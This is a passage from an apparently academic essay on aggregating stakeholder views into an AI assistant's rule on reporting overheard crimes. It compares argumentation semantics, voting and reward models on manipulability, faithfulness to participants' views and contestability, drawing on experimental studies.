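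A privacy group whose arguments all support the same conclusion easily meets the condition. A maker that has run its own tests probably doesn't, since some results will support its case and others will weaken it. The stakeholder with the most information is therefore likely to have the strongest incentive to hide arguments. A drafter can't check the condition without knowing what people are hiding, but could require the maker to publish its test results or commission an independent audit.

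People may also invent arguments. Rahwan and Larson assume that a verifier catches and excludes anyone who does. A verifier could check a claim about error rates, but it is hard to see what it would check in a claim about how much privacy matters. For cases without a verifier, Rahwan and colleagues require, as a second condition, that no argument a participant lacks directly or indirectly defends their focal argument. This condition is demanding because almost any objection has some conceivable reply.

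There is no simple rule for how much to reveal. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which a player wins by giving one reason but loses by adding another, because the extra reason contains a premise the opponent needed. A regulator might make this mistake by adding that the police will have good evidence because the company stores every recording. The privacy group could then reply that storing every recording is unlawful. In another of the paper's examples, the player wins only by revealing everything.

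Stakeholders can also leave voters misinformed by withholding facts before an ordinary vote. But withholding a fact changes the result of a vote only if it sways enough voters, whereas under grounded semantics, hiding one argument can decide the result by itself.

### Copying and exaggerating

Under Dung's semantics, an exact copy of an objection changes nothing, but a reworded copy might. Suppose the stakeholders have settled that C fails because the promise makes an exception for serious danger, and that B fails too, so A is in the grounded extension. Someone then resubmits C as "Nobody agreed to be reported." Unless somebody records that the exception also attacks the new wording, nothing attacks it, and A drops out of the grounded extension. Assumption-based argumentation reduces this risk because, if both wordings rest on the same assumption, a single reply to that assumption defeats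 both.

Gradual methods are sensitive even to exact copies. The table shows A's final strength under DF-QuAD when its starting strength is 0.5. In the last column, two of the three stakeholders also accept the charity's argument that early reports have prevented violence.

| | B and C only | With the charity's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| The maker falsely accepts C, raising it from 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
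| Someone adds a copy of C at 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

If the assistant reports whenever A is above 0.5, either trick reverses the decision in the last column. Copying C doesn't require anyone to lie about their views, because the stakeholder who accepts C will sincerely accept the copy too. The charity could respond by copying its own argument, which would bring A back up to 0.59, but the outcome would then depend on who submits more copies.

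A formula that counts only the strongest objection would ignore copies, but it would also ignore weaker objections that make a separate point. An editor could instead merge duplicates, but that requires judgment, because "reporting breaks a promise" and "reporting will make users distrust the assistant" are related but not the same.

### Misreporting values

Under the Borda rule, the three stakeholders' rankings produce a tie, and the group accepts A because the tie-breaking order favours safety. The maker can prevent this by pretending to rank privacy above fairness, and so can the user by pretending to rank safety last. When critics complained about such manipulation, Borda reportedly replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men" (quoted in Shah's lecture notes on voting).

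If the same three stakeholders vote on which attacks succeed, none of them can gain by lying. C defeats A by two votes to one, which suits the maker and the user, and the regulator has already voted against both attacks. The user can gain by lying, however, if the maker instead ranks safety above privacy and so thinks that only B defeats A. Each attack then has one vote, so both fail and the group accepts A, although two of its members reject it. The user can reverse this result by claiming that B also defeats A.

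Lisowski and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to submit their view of the attacks because this doesn't reveal how they rank the values. They call a set of submissions *justifiable* if a single value-based framework could have produced all of them. Without knowing the rankings, a drafter can still check that each submission fits some ranking. This check catches careless answers but not the user's lie, because the lie fits a ranking of privacy first, fairness second and safety last.

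Methods that average people's rankings vary in how much they reward exaggeration. Suppose nine people put safety in position 1 and a tenth puts it in position 2. The "egalitarian" setting, which minimises the largest disagreement, puts safety at 1.5. If the tenth person claims position 3 instead, the result moves to 2, the position they wanted. The mean moves only from 1.1 to 1.2, and the median stays at 1. The egalitarian setting is meant to protect people with unusual views, but it also rewards people the most for pretending to have them.

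### Choosing what goes into the graph

Whoever drafts the graph can influence the outcome without misreporting anyone's views. If the drafter leaves out the exception to the promise, nothing attacks C, and A is out under every one of Dung's semantics. A's strength under DF-QuAD rose from 0.40 to 0.67 when the replies were drawn as reasons for reporting instead of as answers to objections. A drafter can usually defend each such choice as making the graph clearer, so an observer would find it hard to tell whether the choice was biased.

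The chair of a vote has similar powers. The three stakeholders' majority preferences form a cycle, so if the group compares two values and then puts the winner against the third, the value that enters last always wins. The chair can therefore pick the result by picking the order. But there are only three orders to examine, whereas five arguments allow 20 possible attacks between different arguments, not counting the choice of which arguments to include.

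Opening the graph to everyone shifts power from the drafter to the participants. Someone could anonymously submit the claim that nobody should trust anonymous claims in this consultation. This claim would attack every anonymous argument, including itself. If no other argument attacks it, the framework has no stable extension, and grounded semantics can't accept any argument it attacks. An editor probably should delete self-attacking arguments, but the power to delete arguments would again give the editor control of the agenda.

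A partial remedy is to let stakeholders see the graph and add missing arguments and attacks before anyone computes the outcome. This works better against omissions than against framing, because stakeholders would still be arguing about the proposal the drafter chose to put at the centre.

### Does difficulty deter manipulators?

Even if a lie would help someone, finding it may take too much computation. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed this defence for elections, and *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) applies it to argumentation. In Maher's model, two players take turns adding arguments from their private stocks. One wants a particular argument accepted and the other wants to prevent it. Each move must leave the player's side winning, and a player who can't make such a move loses.

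A problem is *NP-complete* if a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The classes Σᵖ₂ and PSPACE contain problems that researchers believe are even harder.

| Task under grounded semantics | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Compute which arguments the group accepts | fast |
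| Choose which of your arguments to add next | NP-complete |
| Stage a win for one side when both players collude | Σᵖ₂-complete |
| Find a sure way to win after learning the opponent's arguments | PSPACE-complete |

Governatori and colleagues had already proved that choosing a move is NP-complete in a system with structured arguments, even though checking whether a conclusion follows is fast. Maher calls argumentation under grounded semantics "resistant to corruption" because exploiting collusion or espionage is harder than playing the game without them.

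This is weak protection for a specification. The results concern the worst case as graphs grow, but real disputes can be small. A typical article in the French consultations attracted only about six arguments. Someone who held all six would have 64 possible selections to reveal, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. A spy also doesn't need a strategy that is sure to win, because knowing the other side's arguments helps with the next move even if planning the whole game is too hard to compute.

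Choosing which arguments to add is NP-complete for honest players as well as corrupt ones. Under other semantics, even working out the result is hard, because deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred or stable extension is NP-complete, and deciding whether it belongs to every preferred extension is harder still. A drafter who chose such a semantics to hinder manipulators would also make the outcome harder for everyone else to check.

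These classifications still hold even though an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. NP-completeness doesn't depend on it, and neither does Maher's resistance, which assumes only that a standard hierarchy of complexity classes doesn't collapse. But some results assumed the hypothesis to derive minimum running times for argumentation problems, such as counting extensions, and those minimums are no longer a reliable safeguard. The refutation doesn't make large disputes easy to manipulate, because an algorithm faster than exponential can still be very slow.

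### What language models change

The effort of writing arguments used to limit their number. A stakeholder could now use language-model agents, like those that negotiate requirements in ArgRE, to produce objections to a clause they dislike. Models can also reword an objection many times, which makes copies harder to spot, and invent the replies that Rahwan and colleagues' second condition is meant to rule out.

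Some scoring rules would make this very effective. In Rago and Toni's opinion polls, where an argument without votes starts at 0.5, ten objections that nobody has read would lower A from 0.5 to about 0.0005. Unread arguments have no effect under Leite and Martins's rule, but a single vote in favour gives an argument a score of about 0.91. Two objections, each with only its author's vote, would remove more than 99% of a proposal's strength. Requiring a minimum number of votes before an argument counts would block both tactics, but it would also exclude good objections from small groups.

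In an election, adding votes is hard because each one requires another voter or a convincing fake one. An argument-based procedure doesn't limit how many arguments one person can add unless its rules do so explicitly, for example by capping how many each verified participant may submit.

Models can help defenders too. A drafter could use them to group paraphrases, look for missing replies and test whether small changes to the graph reverse the result. If the charity had hidden its doubts about the trials, a model used to criticise the maker's evidence might still have shown that the trials left out teenagers. This would require access to the trial reports, so models are more useful against copying than against hiding. It is unclear whether models help attackers or defenders more overall, though attackers need only one objection to go unanswered.

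### Voting and argument compared

| Attack | Voting | Argument-based procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a verdict | never pays in a majority vote between two options; can pay with three or more | can pay when the group votes on premises, and under all three labelling operators |
| Hide an argument | can mislead voters | can decide the outcome alone, if someone's own evidence undermines their case |
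| Copy or exaggerate | copying needs extra voters | copies work under DF-QuAD, and under Dung's semantics if a reworded copy escapes the reply |
| Misreport a ranking of values | can pay under the Borda rule | can pay whether the group combines rankings or votes on attacks |
| Control the agenda | through the options and their order | through the arguments, the attacks, the scoring and the proposal at the centre |

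Argumentation is easier to manipulate than a simple vote on a single clause, and it can be manipulated at more points. But other people can respond to some of the manipulation, because anyone can attack a false argument in the graph, whereas a false ballot is simply counted. A group could use both methods by building the graph first and then taking a majority vote on the clause itself. Nobody would gain by lying in that vote, and manipulating the graph would work only by persuading voters. However, the vote might go against the reasons the graph supports, as in the reporting example, where majorities accept both replies and still oppose reporting.

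## Does the outcome represent what stakeholders think?

Even if every stakeholder is honest, the resulting rule can misrepresent them in at least four ways:

- *Record*: the graph may not contain the arguments and attacks that people meant.
- *Verdict*: the semantics may accept arguments that people would reject on reflection, or the reverse.
- *Combination*: the collective result may depart from a view that everyone or a majority shares.
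- *Coverage*: the procedure may leave out people whom the rule affects.

A procedure can represent stakeholders faithfully in one sense and not in another. Premise-based voting, for example, can start from an accurate record of their views and still produce a rule that most of them oppose, while a simple poll follows the majority but leaves out its reasons. The preservation theorems cover only the combination of people's argument graphs, which they take as given. Experiments are needed to establish whether the record and the verdicts match what stakeholders think. Researchers have run several, but none used a real AI specification.

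### Do people see the intended attacks?

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) showed people two written dialogues about flu vaccines. At each of five steps, participants rated their agreement with every statement and marked whether it was a reason for or against the earlier ones. The analysis covers 40 responses per dialogue, from 69 people in total who passed language, attention and comprehension checks.

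In the dialogue about vaccinating hospital staff, at most half of the 40 participants found all the intended attacks at each step. Only 30% did at the last step, and seven people did at every step. Most people saw that the statements were connected but disagreed about how. For example, one speaker says that hospital staff don't need flu shots, and the other replies that they should have them because they are exposed to the virus a lot. At the first step, 18 people marked this reply as a reason against the opening claim and 18 as a reason for it. Polberg and Hunter attribute this split to initial confusion, since most people later marked the reply as an attack. Participants also marked support between statements that the researchers couldn't reconstruct as one argument defending another, so a graph with only attacks would have left out part of what they thought.

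In the reporting example, a stakeholder could similarly read "the error rate is low" (B') as a reason to report instead of a reply to the objection about jokes (B). As the DF-QuAD scores showed, that difference can decide whether the assistant reports.

People identify attacks between arguments more accurately when the arguments are carefully built and they can discuss them. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, asked 130 students in Luxembourg to draw the attacks between three to five arguments, first alone and then again after discussing them in a small group. The share of intended attacks they drew rose from 64% to 80%. But the researchers had picked these arguments because people in earlier tests mostly read them as intended. Nobody can select the arguments in a public consultation that way, and if a language model extracts them, it adds its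 own errors.

### Do people accept what the semantics accepts?

Dung's theory predicts that an argument recovers when another argument defeats its only attacker. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 20 people approached in offices and shopping malls in Dubai. In one case, x is the argument that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. Argument y attacks x on the grounds that the battery is new today, and z attacks y on the grounds that the garage was closed today. Participants rated the conclusion of x from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), and the table averages six such cases. The last column applies DF-QuAD to the rescaled ratings. It uses the confidence in y that a separate group of 18 people reported with and without z.

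| Arguments shown | Mean rating of x | Rescaled to 0–1 | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| x and y | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| x, y and z | 5.2 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

So x recovers, but not fully. A labelling can't show the difference, because x is labelled "in" both before the objection and after the reply. DF-QuAD does show an incomplete recovery, but it gives the objection far more weight than participants did. It leaves x below 0.5, although participants still thought the conclusion more likely true than false. This comparison is rough, since a confidence rating isn't necessarily a base score.

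In a second experiment with 47 people, some participants saw two replies to y that also attacked each other. Their confidence in x recovered as much as it did with a single reply. As in the example of Lars, this fits preferred semantics but not grounded semantics, so these participants were less cautious than Caminada.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the first experiment with 103 complete responses and again found that confidence in x recovered incompletely, to 5.2 from an initial 5.6. Showing all the arguments at once gave a similar rating, so the surprise of a late objection probably isn't the cause. They suggest that people may have read the attacks as mutual. If y and z attack each other, z no longer clearly defeats y, and the theory would predict lower confidence in x. Cramer and Guillaume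 (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, had found that students read Rahwan and colleagues' one-way attacks as one-way in only 17% of cases. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people disagree with the semantics or with the graph.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also question whether such findings should change the theory, since people reason badly about probabilities and nobody rejects probability theory for that reason. This argument is a good defence of a theory of how people ought to reason, but a weaker defence of a procedure that is supposed to represent them. If stakeholders wouldn't accept the output of the semantics even after thinking it over, a drafter who thinks they are mistaken still can't present it as their view.

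### Which semantics comes closest?

Guillaume and colleagues also had their students mark each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Besides grounded and preferred semantics, they tested *CF2*, which drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. CF2 works through the graph in the direction of the attacks. When it reaches a group of arguments that all lie on cycles with each other, it picks a largest conflict-free set from the group and deletes whatever that set attacks. In the earlier cycle of three studies that discredit one another, preferred semantics accepts none, while CF2 gives three extensions with one study each.

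The table shows how often each semantics predicted a student's verdict. An argument counts as accepted if every extension contains it, as rejected if every extension attacks it, and as undecided otherwise. The last column comes from a later experiment, which Cramer and Guillaume (2019) report in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*.

| Semantics | Before discussion | After discussion | After discussion, using the student's own drawing | 2019 experiment |
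|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 44% | 49% | 55% | 75% |
| Preferred | 58% | 68% | 63% | 68% |
| CF2 | 60% | 72% | 64% | 75% |

The column on students' own drawings is the most worrying for a drafter. CF2 predicted verdicts better from the researchers' graph than from the graph that the student had just drawn. Collecting each person's graph and computing what follows from it would have misstated more than a third of their verdicts. The graph that each group agreed on did little better, at about 66%. (The published table prints 56.4%, but the counts in the text imply 66.4%.)

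Discussion brought verdicts closer to all three semantics, which may mean that people agree with the theory more once they reflect. It may also mean that they conformed, since the researchers told the groups to seek a consensus and told students that there was one correct answer.

There is little evidence that CF2 predicts people's judgments better than preferred semantics. Their predictions differed on only two arguments, both in one set that 25 students judged. Of the students' 50 final verdicts on those arguments, 28 matched CF2, six matched preferred semantics and 16 matched neither. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* lists three related semantics alongside CF2 as the better predictors, so the result doesn't support CF2 alone.

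The 2019 experiment used twelve graphs of up to eight arguments, in which inhabitants of an imaginary island accuse one another of lying about buried treasure. Grounded semantics and CF2 predicted the 61 students' answers equally well overall, but they fitted different students. Setting aside 12 students whose answers were often incoherent, 22 answered much as grounded semantics predicts, marking most arguments undecided. The other 27 accepted or rejected more of the arguments, and CF2 predicted 80% of their verdicts. Any single semantics would therefore have misrepresented a large part of the group.

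These results help little with the reporting example, where all three semantics leave all five arguments undecided. Both experiments also used a worked example to teach participants that two arguments that attack each other are both undecided. The maker and the regulator take sides between B and B' because they have beliefs about the detector. Guillaume and colleagues told students to set such beliefs aside, and the island setting was meant to ensure they had none to use. Students departed from the predictions more often when the arguments cited a news report that Donald Trump had shot a lion than when the arguments were scientific. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, likewise found that people mostly matched the formal verdicts, with exceptions that seemed to come from what they already knew about the subject.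 People are consulted for this kind of knowledge, even though it interferes with an experiment on semantics.

### Which collective verdict do people want?

In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) tested how people think a divided group should decide. They gave 400 US residents six short stories about committees of ten. In one, an expert advises the government to stock up on flu medicine, someone objects that the expert has a financial interest, and six members reject the objection while four accept it. Participants chose whether the committee should follow the majority and buy the medicine, or declare itself undecided to avoid contradicting any member.

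Overall, 64% of answers followed the majority. The share was 68% when the decision harmed nobody in particular and 59% when it harmed an individual, such as a footballer facing a three-game ban. People were also less willing to override a minority of four than a minority of one. The paper gives 58% and 64% for these two cases, but those figures can't average to 64% overall. Its analysis of variance implies a gap of about 12 points, so the figure for a minority of one was probably close to 70%.

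Telling some participants that every committee member would have to defend the decision, or would share the blame if it proved wrong, made no detectable difference. Caminada and Pigozzi had recommended their operators because every member could defend the outcome, but these participants apparently gave that little weight. Awad and colleagues suggest that defending indecision is also unpleasant, and that every member has to do it. If four of ten members dissent, following the majority causes less total discomfort unless defending a verdict you opposed is at least two and a half times as unpleasant as defending indecision.

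Participants had no clear preference when the majority was narrow and the decision could harm an individual, and a rule on reporting users meets both conditions. The stories also left out the hardest feature of the reporting example, a conflict between the majority on the reasons and the majority on the conclusion, because participants saw only the votes on the reasons. And an undecided committee could postpone its decision or pass it on, whereas an assistant that overhears a threat has to do something.

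### What pooled comparisons lose

Many developers already combine people's preferences without any graph. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a *reward model* that gives each response a score. The AI system then learns to produce responses with high scores. The usual *Bradley-Terry* model assumes that a person prefers response a to response b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)), where u is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The model uses the same scores for everybody, so it treats disagreement between people as noise.

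Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the comparisons depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the data, such as who is choosing. They proved that the scores then rank the options by Borda count. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, and suppose that the data covers every pair equally often. At the best fit, every option a satisfies

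Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(u(a) − u(b)),

where both sums run over the other options b. The left side is a's Borda count, its total share of the vote against the other options. Adding ½ to each side, for a compared with itself, makes the right side the same increasing function of the score for every option. A higher Borda count therefore always means a higher score.

Suppose 60% of people want the assistant to stay silent, with alerting the household as their second choice and calling the police as their last. The other 40% rank alerting the household first, calling the police second and staying silent last.

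| Option | Against silence | Against alerting the household | Against calling the police | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Alert the household | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| Call the police | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The assistant learns to alert the household, although a majority prefers silence to either alternative. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer alerting the household over silence, but only 40% do. If the developer had left out calling the police, which is nobody's first choice, silence would have won. Alerting the household may be a fair compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer may never have chosen the Borda rule, and the outcome depended on which options happened to be in the data.

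Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that social choice theory should inform decisions about who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Somebody has to make these decisions, and social choice theorists have studied similar ones for decades. For example, a developer could combine people's rankings using a rule it has chosen openly, then fit the reward model to the collective ranking.

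*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when scores must be a weighted sum of an option's features, the standard way of fitting those scores can rank an option below one that everybody likes less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that standard alignment methods can leave people much worse off on average than the best available policy would.

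Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, and treating a wide spread as a sign of hidden context. This would show that people disagree about calling the police, but not whether they disagree about the detector or about the promise of confidentiality.

### Equal votes and unequal arguments

A defender of voting can reply that voting counts everyone equally and doesn't require eloquence. An argument graph favours people who can put an objection into words and have time to take part. Under Dung's semantics, a user who hates being overheard but can't explain why contributes nothing, while a company's lawyer can add ten arguments. Letting everyone vote on the arguments only partly fixes this, because people can vote only on what someone else has written.

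This criticism of graphs seems right, but reward models don't guarantee equality either. Someone who makes 500 comparisons counts 500 times unless the developer corrects for it, and paid annotators may differ from the people who will live with the assistant.

The graph represents minority views better than scores do when the minority has a reason that others overlooked. Suppose 2% of users live with a violent partner, and an alert to the household could endanger these users. Their comparisons barely move the scores, but in a graph their objection has full force until somebody answers it. This also lets a single unfounded objection block a clause if nobody replies, and the graph doesn't help a minority that simply wants something different.

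Neither method handles intensity of preference well. A comparison doesn't record how much someone cares, so the Bradley-Terry model estimates strength of preference from how many people agree. In the example, the widest gap in scores is between alerting the household and calling the police, because everyone prefers the former, though they may prefer it only mildly. People split 60 to 40 between silence and alerting the household, which produces the narrowest gap even though they may feel strongly. Extensions don't account for intensity at all. Gradual methods could use intensities that people report, but people would then have a reason to exaggerate.

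A graph can help most with exceptions. Suppose everyone wants silence about minor offences and a report about planned assaults, but the data doesn't record the offence and 70% of the comparisons concern minor ones. Only 30% of the comparisons then favour reporting, so the reward model scores silence higher in every case, even though everyone wants assaults reported. A graph could state the exception as an argument. But if the data does include the overheard conversation, the reward model may learn an exception that people apply consistently but have never put into words. Graphs are therefore better for rare exceptions that somebody can describe, and comparisons for finding common, unspoken ones. A drafter could use both and look for cases where people's choices contradict the arguments they accepted.

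### People who never took part

The experiments studied only the people who took part, so they provide no evidence about coverage. A home assistant also overhears guests, children and neighbours, and its reports can affect people who have never used it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected are least able to get the system corrected. It adds that a transparent system that performs almost perfectly can still be misaligned if it serves one group's goals to another's detriment. Similarly, a procedure could combine the views of makers and paying users flawlessly and still fail guests.

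Organisers of a vote can correct for some missing participants. If a survey reaches too few older people, they can give more weight to the older people who answered, though this assumes that those people resemble the ones who didn't. But in computational argumentation, giving more weight to existing arguments can't add an argument that nobody made.

A graph, however, doesn't require the affected people to be present. The victims' charity can argue that early reports have prevented violence even if no victim takes part, whereas in a poll it would have one vote. But the charity may be wrong about what victims want, since some may fear the police more than they trust them. The drafter would have to ask victims directly, and under Dung's semantics the graph alone won't show whether anyone has asked them.

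## Can people see and contest how the outcome was reached?

Anyone can check a vote on the reporting rule by counting, but the total doesn't show the reasons behind it. An argument graph can show the accepted argument, every argument that attacks it, and what defeats each attacker.

### Following a verdict through the graph

A *dispute tree* lays this out. It starts from the argument that needs explaining, adds every argument that attacks it, and gives one reply to each attacker. The replies may have attackers too, so the process repeats until every attacker has a reply. For A, under the preferred extension {A, B', C'}, the tree contains these steps:

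| Argument | Attacker | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A: report suspected crimes | B: the assistant mistakes jokes for threats | B': its error rate is low |
| A: report suspected crimes | C: reporting breaks a promise | C': the promise excepts serious danger |
| B' | B | B' |
| C' | C | C' |

B' and C' each serve as their own reply, because they attack their attackers back.

Two players can also act out the tree as a dialogue game, with one defending A and the other attacking it. The game needs a rule about who may repeat an argument. Under preferred semantics, the defender may repeat but the attacker may not, so the attacker runs out of moves and A wins. Under grounded semantics, the attacker may repeat but the defender may not, so the defender can't answer B a second time and A fails. Someone reading a transcript could easily miss that the outcome depended on the repetition rule.

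C and C' attack each other, so the same method gives the user an equally good tree for C, which defeats A. The tree for A therefore shows only that accepting A is defensible. {A, B', C'} is one of four preferred extensions, so the explanation also has to include the group's reason for choosing it, which the tree doesn't show. The group may have chosen it because it matched more of the stakeholders' individual verdicts than the others did, because a public authority gave the regulator priority, or because the drafter simply liked it. Stakeholders would react very differently to these reasons.

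Evidence can remove the need for a choice. If an audit defeats B and a court ruling defeats C, every line of the tree can end in an argument that nothing attacks. A then belongs to the grounded extension, and only one preferred extension needs explaining.

A stakeholder can check a dispute tree quickly, even in a large graph, by confirming that every attacker has a reply and that the replies don't conflict. But nobody knows a generally quick way to check that no preferred extension contains a given argument. So people whose arguments lose under preferred semantics may have to trust the software, unlike the losers of a vote, who can recount the ballots.

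### From seeing to contesting

Someone can trace a result without understanding it. For example, a user could follow every row of the table and still not know what would happen if B' were false. Even a user who did know might have no way to get the rule changed.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that to contest a system's decisions, people need explanations, grounds for their challenge and a way to exchange arguments with the system, and that the system must be able to correct itself when a challenge succeeds. They object that most existing explanation methods give a single answer, allow no follow-up questions and don't reveal the steps behind a decision.

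Their example is a bank whose rules refuse loans to anyone who has taken a career break. An applicant can contest the refusal itself or the reasoning behind it, for instance because the break was parental leave. A regulator can contest the whole model because its definition of continuous employment is biased. Similarly, someone the assistant has reported could argue that the report was wrong, that the assistant mistook a film for a threat, or that the specification is based on a misreading of the promise of confidentiality.

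Leofante and colleagues think argumentation suits all of these tasks. A dispute tree can explain the decision, a challenger can state their grounds as a new attack, and recomputing the graph can change the result. But this is a position paper, and they acknowledge that evidence for the claim and complete working systems are still to come.

The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions about them, but this doesn't obviously let anyone challenge the general clause behind a decision. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which might exclude a report that an employee reviewed first. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that human review makes a decision harder to contest, because the person affected also needs to know how the reviewer used the machine's recommendation. It also distinguishes the information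 that justifies using a model on a whole population from the information someone needs to get a past decision revoked. A dispute tree for the reporting clause is the first kind, so it wouldn't help a user whose assistant had misheard a sentence.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks challenges by strength. The strongest challenge shows that a decision was wrong about the person, and the next strongest shows that the available information didn't warrant it. Explanations alone support neither, even when people add their own intuitions. They can show only that the system makes a mistake in some similar case, or that it is inaccurate across similar cases. Stronger challenges need other evidence, such as disagreement about the case between equally good models. The other preferred extensions could play a similar role here if the drafter publishes them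 as well as the tree for A. A user could then point to an equally defensible set of arguments under which the assistant stays silent.

### Which change would reverse the verdict?

With gradual semantics, a person who objects to a verdict can ask how much the numbers would have to change to alter it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives every attack and support a weight between 0 and 1. An argument's base score expresses how strongly people believe it, and the weight expresses how relevant the argument is to the one it attacks or supports. The method searches for weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength.

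In the reporting example, A had a strength of 0.56 under DF-QuAD when two of the three stakeholders accepted E, the victims' charity's argument that early reports have prevented violence, and every weight was implicitly 1. Changing only the weights can move A's strength anywhere between 0.22, when E's support has a weight of 0, and 0.83, when the objections do. The method also measures how sensitive A is to each weight. A small change in the weight of E's support has three times the effect of the same change in the weight of either attack, and lowering the support's weight below 5/6 brings A under 0.5. The user can now see that the most productive point to dispute is how strongly past successes count as evidence about this assistant.

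Yin and colleagues tested the search on random graphs without cycles, each containing 10 to 100 arguments. It always reached the target, in under 1.5 seconds on average. But reversing the verdict isn't a reason to adopt a set of weights, since in this example some weights justify reporting and others justify silence. A manipulator could also use the same search to find which number to attack.

People can often change only some of the base scores in an argument graph. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes to base scores that would put a graph's final conclusions in a desired order. The study used 100 random layered graphs for each of four shapes, with 59 to 104 arguments per graph.

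| Base scores that may change | Share of graphs in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| All arguments | 99–100% |
| Intermediate layers only | 24–87% |
| First layer only | 0–3% |

Basic evidence would go in the first layer, which contains the arguments that nothing attacks or supports. So in these graphs, correcting the evidence alone almost never produced the desired order. Kampik and colleagues note that the search may have missed some solutions. DF-QuAD probably also contributes to this result, because when an argument has dozens of attackers and supporters, total attack and total support are both close to 1 and nearly cancel out, so changes to earlier layers barely affect the conclusion. Real disputes may have sparser graphs, in which evidence would matter more.

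Kampik and colleagues also warn that raising an argument's score can first help a conclusion and then hurt it, or the reverse. Suppose the argument that the company stores every recording supports A, because the police will have good evidence. It also supports two privacy objections to A, which have base scores of 0 and so get all their strength from it. With no other arguments and a base score of 0.5, A has these strengths under DF-QuAD:

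| Score of "the company stores every recording" | Final strength of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who opposes reporting would want people to be half convinced that the company stores recordings, but nobody would guess that from the drawing. By contrast, when people vote on a rule, its opponents don't have to work out which way to vote.

A successful challenge can also change later decisions. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) distinguishes *local* contestability, which corrects one case, from *global* contestability, which corrects the reasoning for future cases too. Their system, ArgEval, uses a language model to turn clinical guidelines for a brain tumour into a general graph of arguments for each treatment, then removes the arguments that don't apply to a particular patient.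 Dejl and colleagues corrected the advice for one patient by adjusting some base scores and clarifying two descriptions. After these changes, the share of recommendations that matched rules approved by an oncologist rose from 80% to 88% across 360 simulated patients.

The researchers had deliberately picked a version of the system that performed moderately, and they made the corrections themselves, so this doesn't show that doctors could do the same. They also had an answer key, which doesn't exist for a disputed clause on reporting. A correction to such a clause that satisfies one user also changes the rule for everybody else, so other stakeholders would need a chance to object before it took effect.

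The power to edit the graph also needs limits. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system that lets reviewers reject, add or modify arguments and then recomputes the scores. The system removes a rejected argument from the calculation but keeps it in the record, so others can see what the reviewer did. Each argument a reviewer adds gets a base score of 0.85. In the reporting example, one reviewer's new objection with that score would lower A from 0.56 to 0.37 under DF-QuAD and stop the assistant from reporting.

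### A trial with five people

A small trial of ArgSolve, Dickie's platform for bipolar ABA, tested the procedure with users. Participants propose arguments, suggest attacks and supports, and combine their suggestions using a voting method the host chooses. The platform then computes the extensions. Five people with no training in formal logic debated for ten minutes whether remote work is more productive than in-person work, and Dickie interviewed them afterwards.

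Dickie reports that ArgSolve improved on ordinary discussion in expressiveness, comprehension and perceived fairness. The study had no control group, and participants compared ArgSolve with their memories of debating on social media and forums. They said arguments were easier to follow on ArgSolve and they could see when somebody had failed to answer an objection. The study did not test whether they understood the debate better.

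The claim about expressiveness rests on an example Dickie constructed, in which two religious groups call euthanasia immoral for contradictory reasons and a third accepts it. The preferred extensions separate all three views, but the pro-and-con tree of the debate site Kialo doesn't separate the two groups that call euthanasia immoral. Preferred extensions would also separate the views of the maker and the user, who both oppose reporting but for different reasons.

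All five thought the method of combining their views was fair. But they used strict majority rule throughout, because they considered it fair by definition. Their approval is therefore better evidence that people trust majority voting than that they trust argumentation.

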